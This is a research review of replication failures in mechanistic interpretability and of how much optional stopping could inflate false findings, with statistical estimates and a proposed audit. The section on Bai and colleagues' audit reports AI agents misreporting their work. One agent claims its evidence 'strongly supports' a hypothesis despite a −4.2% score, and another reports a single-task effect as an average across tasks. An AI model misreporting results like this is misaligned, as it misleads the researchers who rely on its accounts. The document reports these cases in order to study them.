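In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Replacing them with a feature for another word changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line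 end with that word 70% of the time, far more often than would be expected by chance.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Like the Anthropic team, Jacopin used cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict what later layers will compute. The experiments covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and Jacopin registered the criteria for the largest ones before running them.

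In all seven, the intervention worked at only one position, as in the original, but that position was the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme, or in one case the token before that. Jacopin then intervened at the line break and let the model write the whole line. In one Gemma setup, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but only from 17 to 23 when Jacopin excluded lines that ended in the added word itself.

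Jacopin also ran a test that needed no transcoder. Two poems were identical up to the end of the third line, where their rhymes differed. Jacopin copied the activations at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer, and let Gemma write the fourth line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four without the copied activations. A difference that small could easily be chance, and an effect near 70% would have been obvious.

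Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models. Jacopin also had to find the features differently, because the tools the Anthropic team used were not available for the open transcoders. The team did not report how strongly it intervened, and the best strength in Jacopin's tests varied by a factor of 25. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen did reproduce planning in 2026, in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and found that it became stronger in larger models.

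Jacopin also retested a result from an earlier version of the paper. That version used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, and reported that steering made Llama less likely to keep the poem's original rhyme. With 540 lines per condition, the p-value was 0.048. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.0042 that Jacopin had set to allow for multiple comparisons, so Jacopin reports that the effect did not replicate.

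### The greater-than circuit again

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a mostly successful replication. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found neurons that let GPT-2 small complete a phrase with a later year than the one in the prompt. These neurons lower the scores of earlier years and raise the scores of later ones. Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model to see whether it would reveal a similar mechanism.

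They chose features using one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten likeliest next tokens, they took the 16 most influential features, then picked the clearest and most interesting by hand. They examined these on about 100 prompts with different starting years. Several features raised the scores of later years, so a different method again found parts that favor later years.

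The details matched less well. The neurons in the earlier study adjusted to the starting year, while Goodfire's top feature raised the scores of much the same late years whatever the starting year. It could raise the score for 1762 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. Both look like greater-than features on the prompt used to select them, and their limits showed up only on other prompts. Since Goodfire chose the examples by hand, we cannot tell what share of the features would pass a stricter test.

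### Rerunning the code

Bai and colleagues used their AI evaluator to rerun 30 projects. Ten were attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, ten were agents' answers to open questions, and ten were code repositories written by human researchers. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, so at least eight of the ten human-written repositories must have failed one.

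Most of the failures were practical, such as missing packages, models that did not load and arrays of the wrong shape, so they do not show that 90% of the findings were false. The agents often fixed such errors a few steps later. The scoring was also strict, because a project failed a check if it did so in any of three evaluation runs. If each run had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound project, the project would fail 27% of the time.

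Some problems were more serious. A human-written repository for erasing knowledge from language models lacked the code for two kinds of experiment reported in its paper. An AI agent replicating the IOI circuit concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2% on the agent's own measure of retained performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes repeat published conclusions they remember from training. In another project, a human reviewer noticed that an agent had reported a neuron's effect on one task as an average over several.

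Rerunning code can expose missing experiments and misreported numbers, but it is a poor way to detect optional stopping. If a researcher stopped after a lucky run of prompts and saved those prompts, rerunning the code on them will reproduce the lucky result.

### Sorting the failures by cause

| Study | What failed | Main cause | Could it expose a lucky stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | One feature as the cause of IOI errors | Confound | Partly, since it used new prompts from the same templates |
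| Bal | Matches that never activate | Flawed dictionary | No |
| Cho and colleagues | Lasting effects in some SAEs but not others | Differences between dictionaries | No, since it tested no earlier finding |
| Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues | Features missing from a retrained SAE | Unstable dictionary | No |
| Jacopin, on planning | Planning at the line break | Different model, missing detail | No, since the model and method changed |
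| Jacopin, on the earlier Llama result | A drop in the original rhyme | Possibly chance | Yes |
| Goodfire | Some features did not adjust to the year | Selection on one prompt | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Broken code, missing experiments | Missing detail | No, since it reran the same code |

Two explanations sometimes conflict even though neither experiment went wrong. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same behavior. A third team later found that both accounts were partly right but hard to compare because their methods differed, so testing more prompts would not have settled the disagreement.

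Nobody has traced any of these failures to early stopping. Jacopin's earlier Llama result is the only one that looks much like chance, and there is no sign that Jacopin stopped at 20 lines because of the results from those lines. This is weak evidence that early stopping is rare, because none of the studies was designed to detect it and most of the retests could not have revealed it. The studies are also not a random sample of the field, because researchers chose cases that seemed interesting or easy to test.

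A study designed to detect optional stopping would retest many published claims, each with the same feature, SAE and measure, on a fixed number of new prompts. If researchers often stopped when their results happened to look strong, the new effects would be smaller on average than the published ones. They would also be smaller if researchers had reported the best of many features, so the replicators would need to know when the original researchers looked at their results and why they stopped. Published papers rarely include this information, but researchers could record it automatically by logging each run and each look at the results.

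## How many reported findings optional stopping could explain

Retests have not shown how common early stopping is in interpretability, and nobody seems to have measured it directly. Asiaee describes monitoring results and adjusting the prompts as part of normal work, but does not count how often researchers stop because of the results. Without such a count, we can only calculate how many findings optional stopping could explain under stated assumptions. The estimates below are our own.

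### From error rates to false findings

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims of the form "ablating this feature does more damage than ablating its control." Let π be the share of these claims that are true, a the actual type I error rate once we allow for extra looks, and w the power. The tests will support about 1,000 × πw true claims and 1,000 × (1 − π)a false ones, so

false share = (1 − π)a / [(1 − π)a + πw].

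If researchers test 1,000 claims with 80% power and one claim in ten is true, a single look at the 5% level produces 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the findings are false. Ten looks raise the type I error rate to about 19.3% for continuous measurements. Researchers then report about 174 false findings along with the 80 true ones, so 68% of the findings are false. If half of the claims are true, going from one look to ten raises the percentage of false findings from 6% to 19%.

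Some of these false findings would have occurred with a single look, so we count only the extra ones to isolate the effect of optional stopping. When one claim in ten is true, ten looks add about 129 false findings, which is 51% of all reported findings. When half the claims are true, ten looks add about 72, or 14%.

The result depends heavily on π, and there is little evidence on π in interpretability. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, 45% of 405 features passed an ablation test, but those features were already known to be active before a particular word. Khera's procedure selected only six of 89 candidates and may have missed some that mattered. A value near 0.5 seems reasonable for claims that researchers have good reason to believe before testing, and 0.1 or less for candidates from a broad search.

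### Varying the assumptions

The table gives the false share for three values of π. The "ten looks" rows assume that researchers test at the 5% level each time and stop at the first significant result.

| Assumptions | Half of claims true | 30% true | 10% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, 80% power | 6% | 13% | 36% |
| Ten looks in a tenth of tests, 80% power | 7% | 16% | 42% |
| Ten looks in half of tests, 80% power | 13% | 26% | 58% |
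| Ten looks in every test, 80% power | 19% | 36% | 68% |
| Ten looks in every test, 100% power | 16% | 31% | 63% |
| Ten looks in every test, 50% power | 28% | 47% | 78% |
| 1,000 looks in every test, 100% power | 35% | 55% | 83% |

Extra looks also help researchers find real effects, so assuming that power stays at 80% overstates the share of reported findings that are false. A researcher who has 80% power at the first look and adds another batch of the same size before each later look has about 98% power by the second look and almost 100% by the third. But even 100% power lowers the false share by only a few percentage points, because power can rise by at most a quarter, from 80% to 100%, while the type I error rate almost quadruples.

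Milder forms of optional stopping do much less harm. The researcher who tested the repeated-name feature at 20 prompts and again at 30 had a type I error rate of 5.6%. At that rate and 80% power, about 7% of reported findings would be false if half of the tested claims are true, and 39% if a tenth are. Both figures are barely higher than they would be with one look.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) raises two objections that apply to this kind of estimate. The first is that nobody can calculate the error rate of a researcher who never set a number of looks. This is true of any individual study, so the table covers a range from one look to 1,000.

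The other objection is that optional stopping does not bias a conclusion about direction if the researcher would have stopped for a significant result either way. Under the null, such a researcher is as likely to find that the feature does less damage than its control as that it does more, so only half of the false positives support the claim. But ten looks still raise the rate of false positives that support it from 2.5% of tests to about 9.7%. If researchers report only results in the predicted direction, the share of reported findings that are false then rises from 3% to 11% when half of the claims are true, and from 22% to 52% when a tenth are.

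A second experiment removes most of the harm from optional stopping, even if the researcher peeks just as much. With ten looks in each of two independent experiments, a false claim passes both at most 3.7% of the time (0.193 × 0.193), and a true claim passes both at least 64% of the time. The share of passing claims that are false is then at most 5.5% if half of the claims tested are true and 34% if a tenth are. Both figures are slightly lower than for one experiment with one look. This works only if the researcher would have reported a failed second experiment.

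### How often psychologists peek

Data on researchers' actual behavior come from other fields. In the survey of psychologists mentioned earlier, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. About 16% admitted to stopping earlier than planned because they had found the result they were looking for. In a second group, whose truthful answers would earn a larger donation to charity, the figures were 58% and 23%.

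These are the shares of researchers who had ever done it, and they are a poor guide to how many findings it affected. Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, compare using such figures to estimating church attendance from the share of people who have ever entered a church. They asked 1,138 German psychologists whether they had used each of ten questionable practices and, if so, in what percentage of their published findings. On average, the share of researchers who admitted to a practice was about five times the share of findings it affected. For example, 47% admitted that they had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but the practice affected only about 10% of findings across all respondents.

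If the same ratio held for the 56% who decided whether to collect more data after looking at the results, the practice would affect about 11% of findings. This is close to the second row of the table, where optional stopping raises the false share by only one to six percentage points. But the ratio varies between practices, and people may underestimate how often they engage in practices they are not proud of.

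Fiedler and Schwarz also point out that the survey question about collecting more data covers some legitimate conduct, such as planning a new study because of earlier results or using a sequential test designed for repeated looks at the data. An honest "yes" therefore doesn't always mean that a researcher invalidated an ordinary test's limit on false positives.

Psychologists pay for each participant, so stopping early saves them money. An interpretability researcher saves almost nothing by stopping at 200 prompts instead of 2,000, which should make stopping early less tempting. But adding prompts to rescue a weak result also costs almost nothing, and as Vaccaro notes of experiments on AI agents, the paper may show no trace of the attempts. Interpretability researchers may therefore stop early less often than psychologists and extend their experiments more often.

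### What simulated researchers can get away with

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed that ordinary flexibility can support an absurd conclusion. They reported that people who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" became nearly a year and a half younger, with p = 0.040. They then simulated 15,000 experiments for each of several common practices to see how often each would produce a false positive at the 5% level:

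| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Add ten observations per group to the first 20 if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Choose between two related measures or use their average | 9.5% |
| Decide whether to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Leave out one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Adding data once was the least harmful of the four, but checking more often produced more false positives. A researcher who started with ten observations per group, and tested after each new pair up to 50 per group, got a false positive 22.1% of the time. Starting with 20 per group reduced this to 16.3%, and testing only after every 20 further observations reduced it to 10.4%.

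The arithmetic holds for any continuous measurement, including the fall in the logit difference. The limit of 50 observations per group is less realistic for interpretability, where a researcher can keep adding prompts into the thousands. The simulations don't show how often anyone behaves this way. The last row of the table may be the most useful here, because an interpretability researcher has at least as many choices of metric, ablation and control as a psychologist has of measures and conditions. With a type I error rate of 60.7% and 80% power, 43% of the positive findings would be false if half of the tested claims were true, and 87% would be false if a tenth were.

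### Watching people stop

A/B tests resemble interpretability experiments more closely. A company randomly shows each visitor to its website one of two or more versions of a page and compares how many people click. The person running the test can check the result with no effort and end the test at any time.

Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, studied 2,101 tests that companies started on the Optimizely platform in April 2014. The platform showed a running "chance to beat the baseline," which was one minus a one-sided p-value. The researchers used daily records to compare tests just below 90% with tests just above it. These tests should be nearly identical apart from luck, so a jump in the stopping rate at 90% suggests that people stopped because of the displayed number.

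They found such a jump and estimated that reaching the mark influenced 57% of experimenters. However, the jump was significant (p < 0.10) in only nine of the 15 ranges they tried around the 90% mark.

The platform declared a winner at 95%, not 90%, so people seem to have had their own idea of a good enough result, as an interpretability researcher without a formal threshold might. They also ended tests with small effects sooner than tests with large ones. Berman and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted to stop before a small, lucky gain disappeared.

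To estimate the effect of optional stopping, they compared the results on the last day with the results they would have got using the previous day's effect size. Optional stopping raised the false discovery rate from 33% to 42% among the affected tests, and from 33% to 38% among all tests. Another version of the study, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, estimates that 73% of experimenters stopped when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, and that this raised the false discovery rate in affected tests from 33% to 40%.

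A third of the findings were therefore false even without optional stopping, because the threshold was lenient and about three quarters of the changes had no effect. At the 90% and 10% marks, a change with no effect had a 20% chance of appearing as a winner or a loser. At the stricter marks of 95% and 5%, the false discovery rate among all tests rose only from 23% to 27%.

By the formula, a rise in the false share from 33% to 40% means that the ratio of false findings to true ones grew by about 35%, whereas ten looks with unchanged power would almost quadruple it. If optional stopping raised the ratio as much in interpretability as in these A/B tests, the false share would rise from 6% to 8% when half of the claims are true, and from 36% to 43% when a tenth are.

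*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* examined 2,270 tests by 242 companies on another platform, looking for signs of manipulation in the p-values around several significance thresholds. It reports "essentially no evidence for p-hacking," and its simulations suggest that the methods would have detected even a modest amount. Possible explanations include companies learning from experience and having a financial reason to want the truth. However, Zaidi, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), writing from Meta in *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation*, say that people who run such tests are increasingly motivated to peek to save resources.

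Neither study closely matches academic research. A company that adopts a useless change loses money, while a researcher who reports a useless feature may gain a publication. Website tests also last days or weeks, whereas an interpretability script can check the result a thousand times in a few minutes. But few interpretability researchers watch a running p-value, so most have no exact threshold at which to stop.

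The research on A/B tests supports paying attention to π. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, which covers 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments, found that between 18% and 25% of results significant at the 5% level were false, mainly because about 70% of the changes tested had no effect. In the table above, the false share likewise rises by 30 percentage points when the share of claims that are true falls from a half to a tenth, even if nobody peeks.

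### Results too strong for peeking

All these estimates are for results that only have to reach p < 0.05, and they would be far smaller for much stronger results. If the null is true, each look has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving a p-value below one in a million, so the chance that any of 1,000 looks does so is at most 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. This bound holds however much the looks overlap, and the true chance is lower because neighboring looks share most of their data.

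Suppose only half of the real effects are strong enough to reach this threshold. With 1,000 looks in every test, the share of reported findings that are false is at most 0.2% if half of the tested claims are true and 1.8% if a tenth are. At p < 0.001, the same reasoning limits the chance of a false positive to 1% for ten looks but gives no useful limit for 1,000, because 1,000 × 0.001 is 1.

The bound covers repeated looks at one claim, not a search through many claims. If a researcher takes 1,000 looks at each of 20,000 useless features, up to 20 features could reach a p-value of one in a million by chance. The bound also assumes that each p-value would be valid on its own, which is often false when prompts share a template.

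A very strong result can still support the wrong claim. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a link between "the keys" and GPT-2 small's errors with a p-value of about 10⁻³², which even a trillion looks at the data could not plausibly produce by chance. Yet the feature they first suspected failed its ablation test. The dictionary also did not improve predictions of the errors. A classifier using the 768 raw activations distinguished failures from successes as well as one using the 100 strongest features, with scores of 0.929 and 0.927, where guessing scores 0.5.

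### Which claims are at risk

How much of this applies to interpretability depends on how many claims are close to a threshold, how many are far beyond it, and how many have no test at all. Nobody has counted all three groups, but the last is probably the largest, since significance tests are uncommon in the field. In the audit by Bai and colleagues, the published failure rates imply that between 13 and 24 of the 30 projects lacked error bars, confidence intervals or tests for their key results. The human-written repositories did about as well overall as the AI agents' projects (they passed 79% of all checks, against 75% to 76%), but the overall rates don't show how the human-written ones did on error bars.

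A claim reported without a statistical test may still have strong evidence, and readers can often judge this themselves from the average difference between the feature and its control, the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and the number of independent prompts, n. Dividing the average by the standard deviation and multiplying by √n gives the usual test statistic, which has to be about 4.9 for a p-value of one in a million. The average difference needed to reach that is 0.11 standard deviations with 2,000 prompts, 0.49 with 100, and 0.89 with 30.

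Many claims that rest on thousands of varied prompts would easily pass this check, and the effects in that audit were rarely marginal. But an effect can look large because the sample was small and the researcher stopped sampling when the result looked strong. Readers cannot rule this out without the standard deviation and the number of prompts.

Findings with p-values close to the significance threshold deserve suspicion even if the researcher tested the data only once. In that case, with 80% power, 16% of findings with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 would be false if half of the tested claims were true, and 63% if a tenth were. A researcher who stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will usually get a p-value in or near this range, so a reader cannot tell from the p-value alone whether the researcher stopped early.

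The table below gives our estimates of the share of reported findings that optional stopping could explain. We count only the false findings that optional stopping adds, not those that a single look at the data would have produced anyway. For the p < 0.001 row, we assume 31% power, which is what a test with 80% power at the 5% level has at this stricter threshold.

| Reported result | How often researchers look | Half of claims true | 10% true |
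|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | Ten times in a tenth of tests | 2% | 9% |
| p < 0.05 | Ten times in every test | 14% | 51% |
| p < 0.001 | Ten times in every test | at most 3% | at most 20% |
| p below one in a million | 1,000 times in every test | at most 0.2% | at most 2% |

Optional stopping could therefore plausibly explain between about 2% and about half of claims near the 0.05 threshold. The surveys and the A/B tests suggest that the true share is in the lower part of that range, unless interpretability researchers peek much more than people in other fields. For claims far beyond the threshold, optional stopping could explain at most about 2%. Claims with no test could belong in any row, so their range runs from almost zero to about half until someone works out how strong the evidence is.

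These limits do not apply if far fewer than a tenth of the claims tested are true, as in an uncorrected search through a whole dictionary. Most findings at the 5% level would then be false even with one look, and correcting for the size of the search matters more than the stopping rule. Overstatement may also be more common than early stopping. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), an AI annotator judged that, on average, 64% of the claims in 16 circuit-discovery papers went beyond their causal evidence. The paper warns against treating this as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy.

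### Replaying published experiments

An audit could replace much of this guesswork. The auditors would replay published experiments in their original order and calculate an e-process for each, as if someone had been betting against the null all along:

1. Draw a random sample of papers that released their code and prompts, and pick the main ablation or patching result from each.
2. Before running anything, write down the null hypothesis and the score for each experiment, and choose one betting rule for all of them.
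3. Run the prompts in the order the original researchers used, recording the wealth and the ordinary p-value after each one.
4. Note whether the wealth had reached 20 by the end of the original data, and when the p-value first fell below 0.05.

A finding whose wealth reached 20 meets the 5% standard regardless of the original stopping rule. A lower figure would not prove the finding false, because betting tests sometimes miss real effects. For example, the repeated-name feature reached only 11.8 with the method of mixtures.

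The timing of the first significant result would be better evidence of how researchers behaved. If they stopped because they had reached significance, the p-value would tend to first cross 0.05 at the end of the data, whereas with a number of prompts fixed in advance, the p-value for a strong effect would usually cross much earlier. One late crossing is weak evidence, but many across a hundred papers would be hard to explain without optional stopping, unless the researchers had chosen sample sizes only just large enough to detect their effects. Berman and colleagues detected early stopping in a similar way, except that they could see the daily decisions directly.

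The auditors already know the published results, so they should have as little freedom as possible in choosing the bets. The rule that Asiaee uses would work for scores between 0 and 1. It starts with a bet of zero and calculates each later bet from the earlier scores, so the auditors have nothing to adjust for a particular paper. If the original order is lost, the auditors could use a fixed bet or a fixed mixture of bets. The final wealth then doesn't depend on the order of the scores, but the auditors couldn't tell when the first significant result occurred.

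With a hundred experiments, auditors could estimate to within about ten percentage points the share that reach a wealth of 20. The work looks manageable, because the AI evaluator built by Bai and colleagues took about an hour for each human-written repository, including an attempt to reproduce the results, and human reviewers averaged 3.35 hours. Broken code, which was common in that study, would slow the audit. Papers with working code may also come from unusually careful researchers, so the audit could make the field look better than it is.

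Replaying the published data would not reveal abandoned runs, rejected features or discarded early prompts. To find those, the auditors would need a record of the whole search. Projects by AI agents are a good place to start, because the agents already produce plans and intermediate logs that may record each time they checked the results and what they did next.
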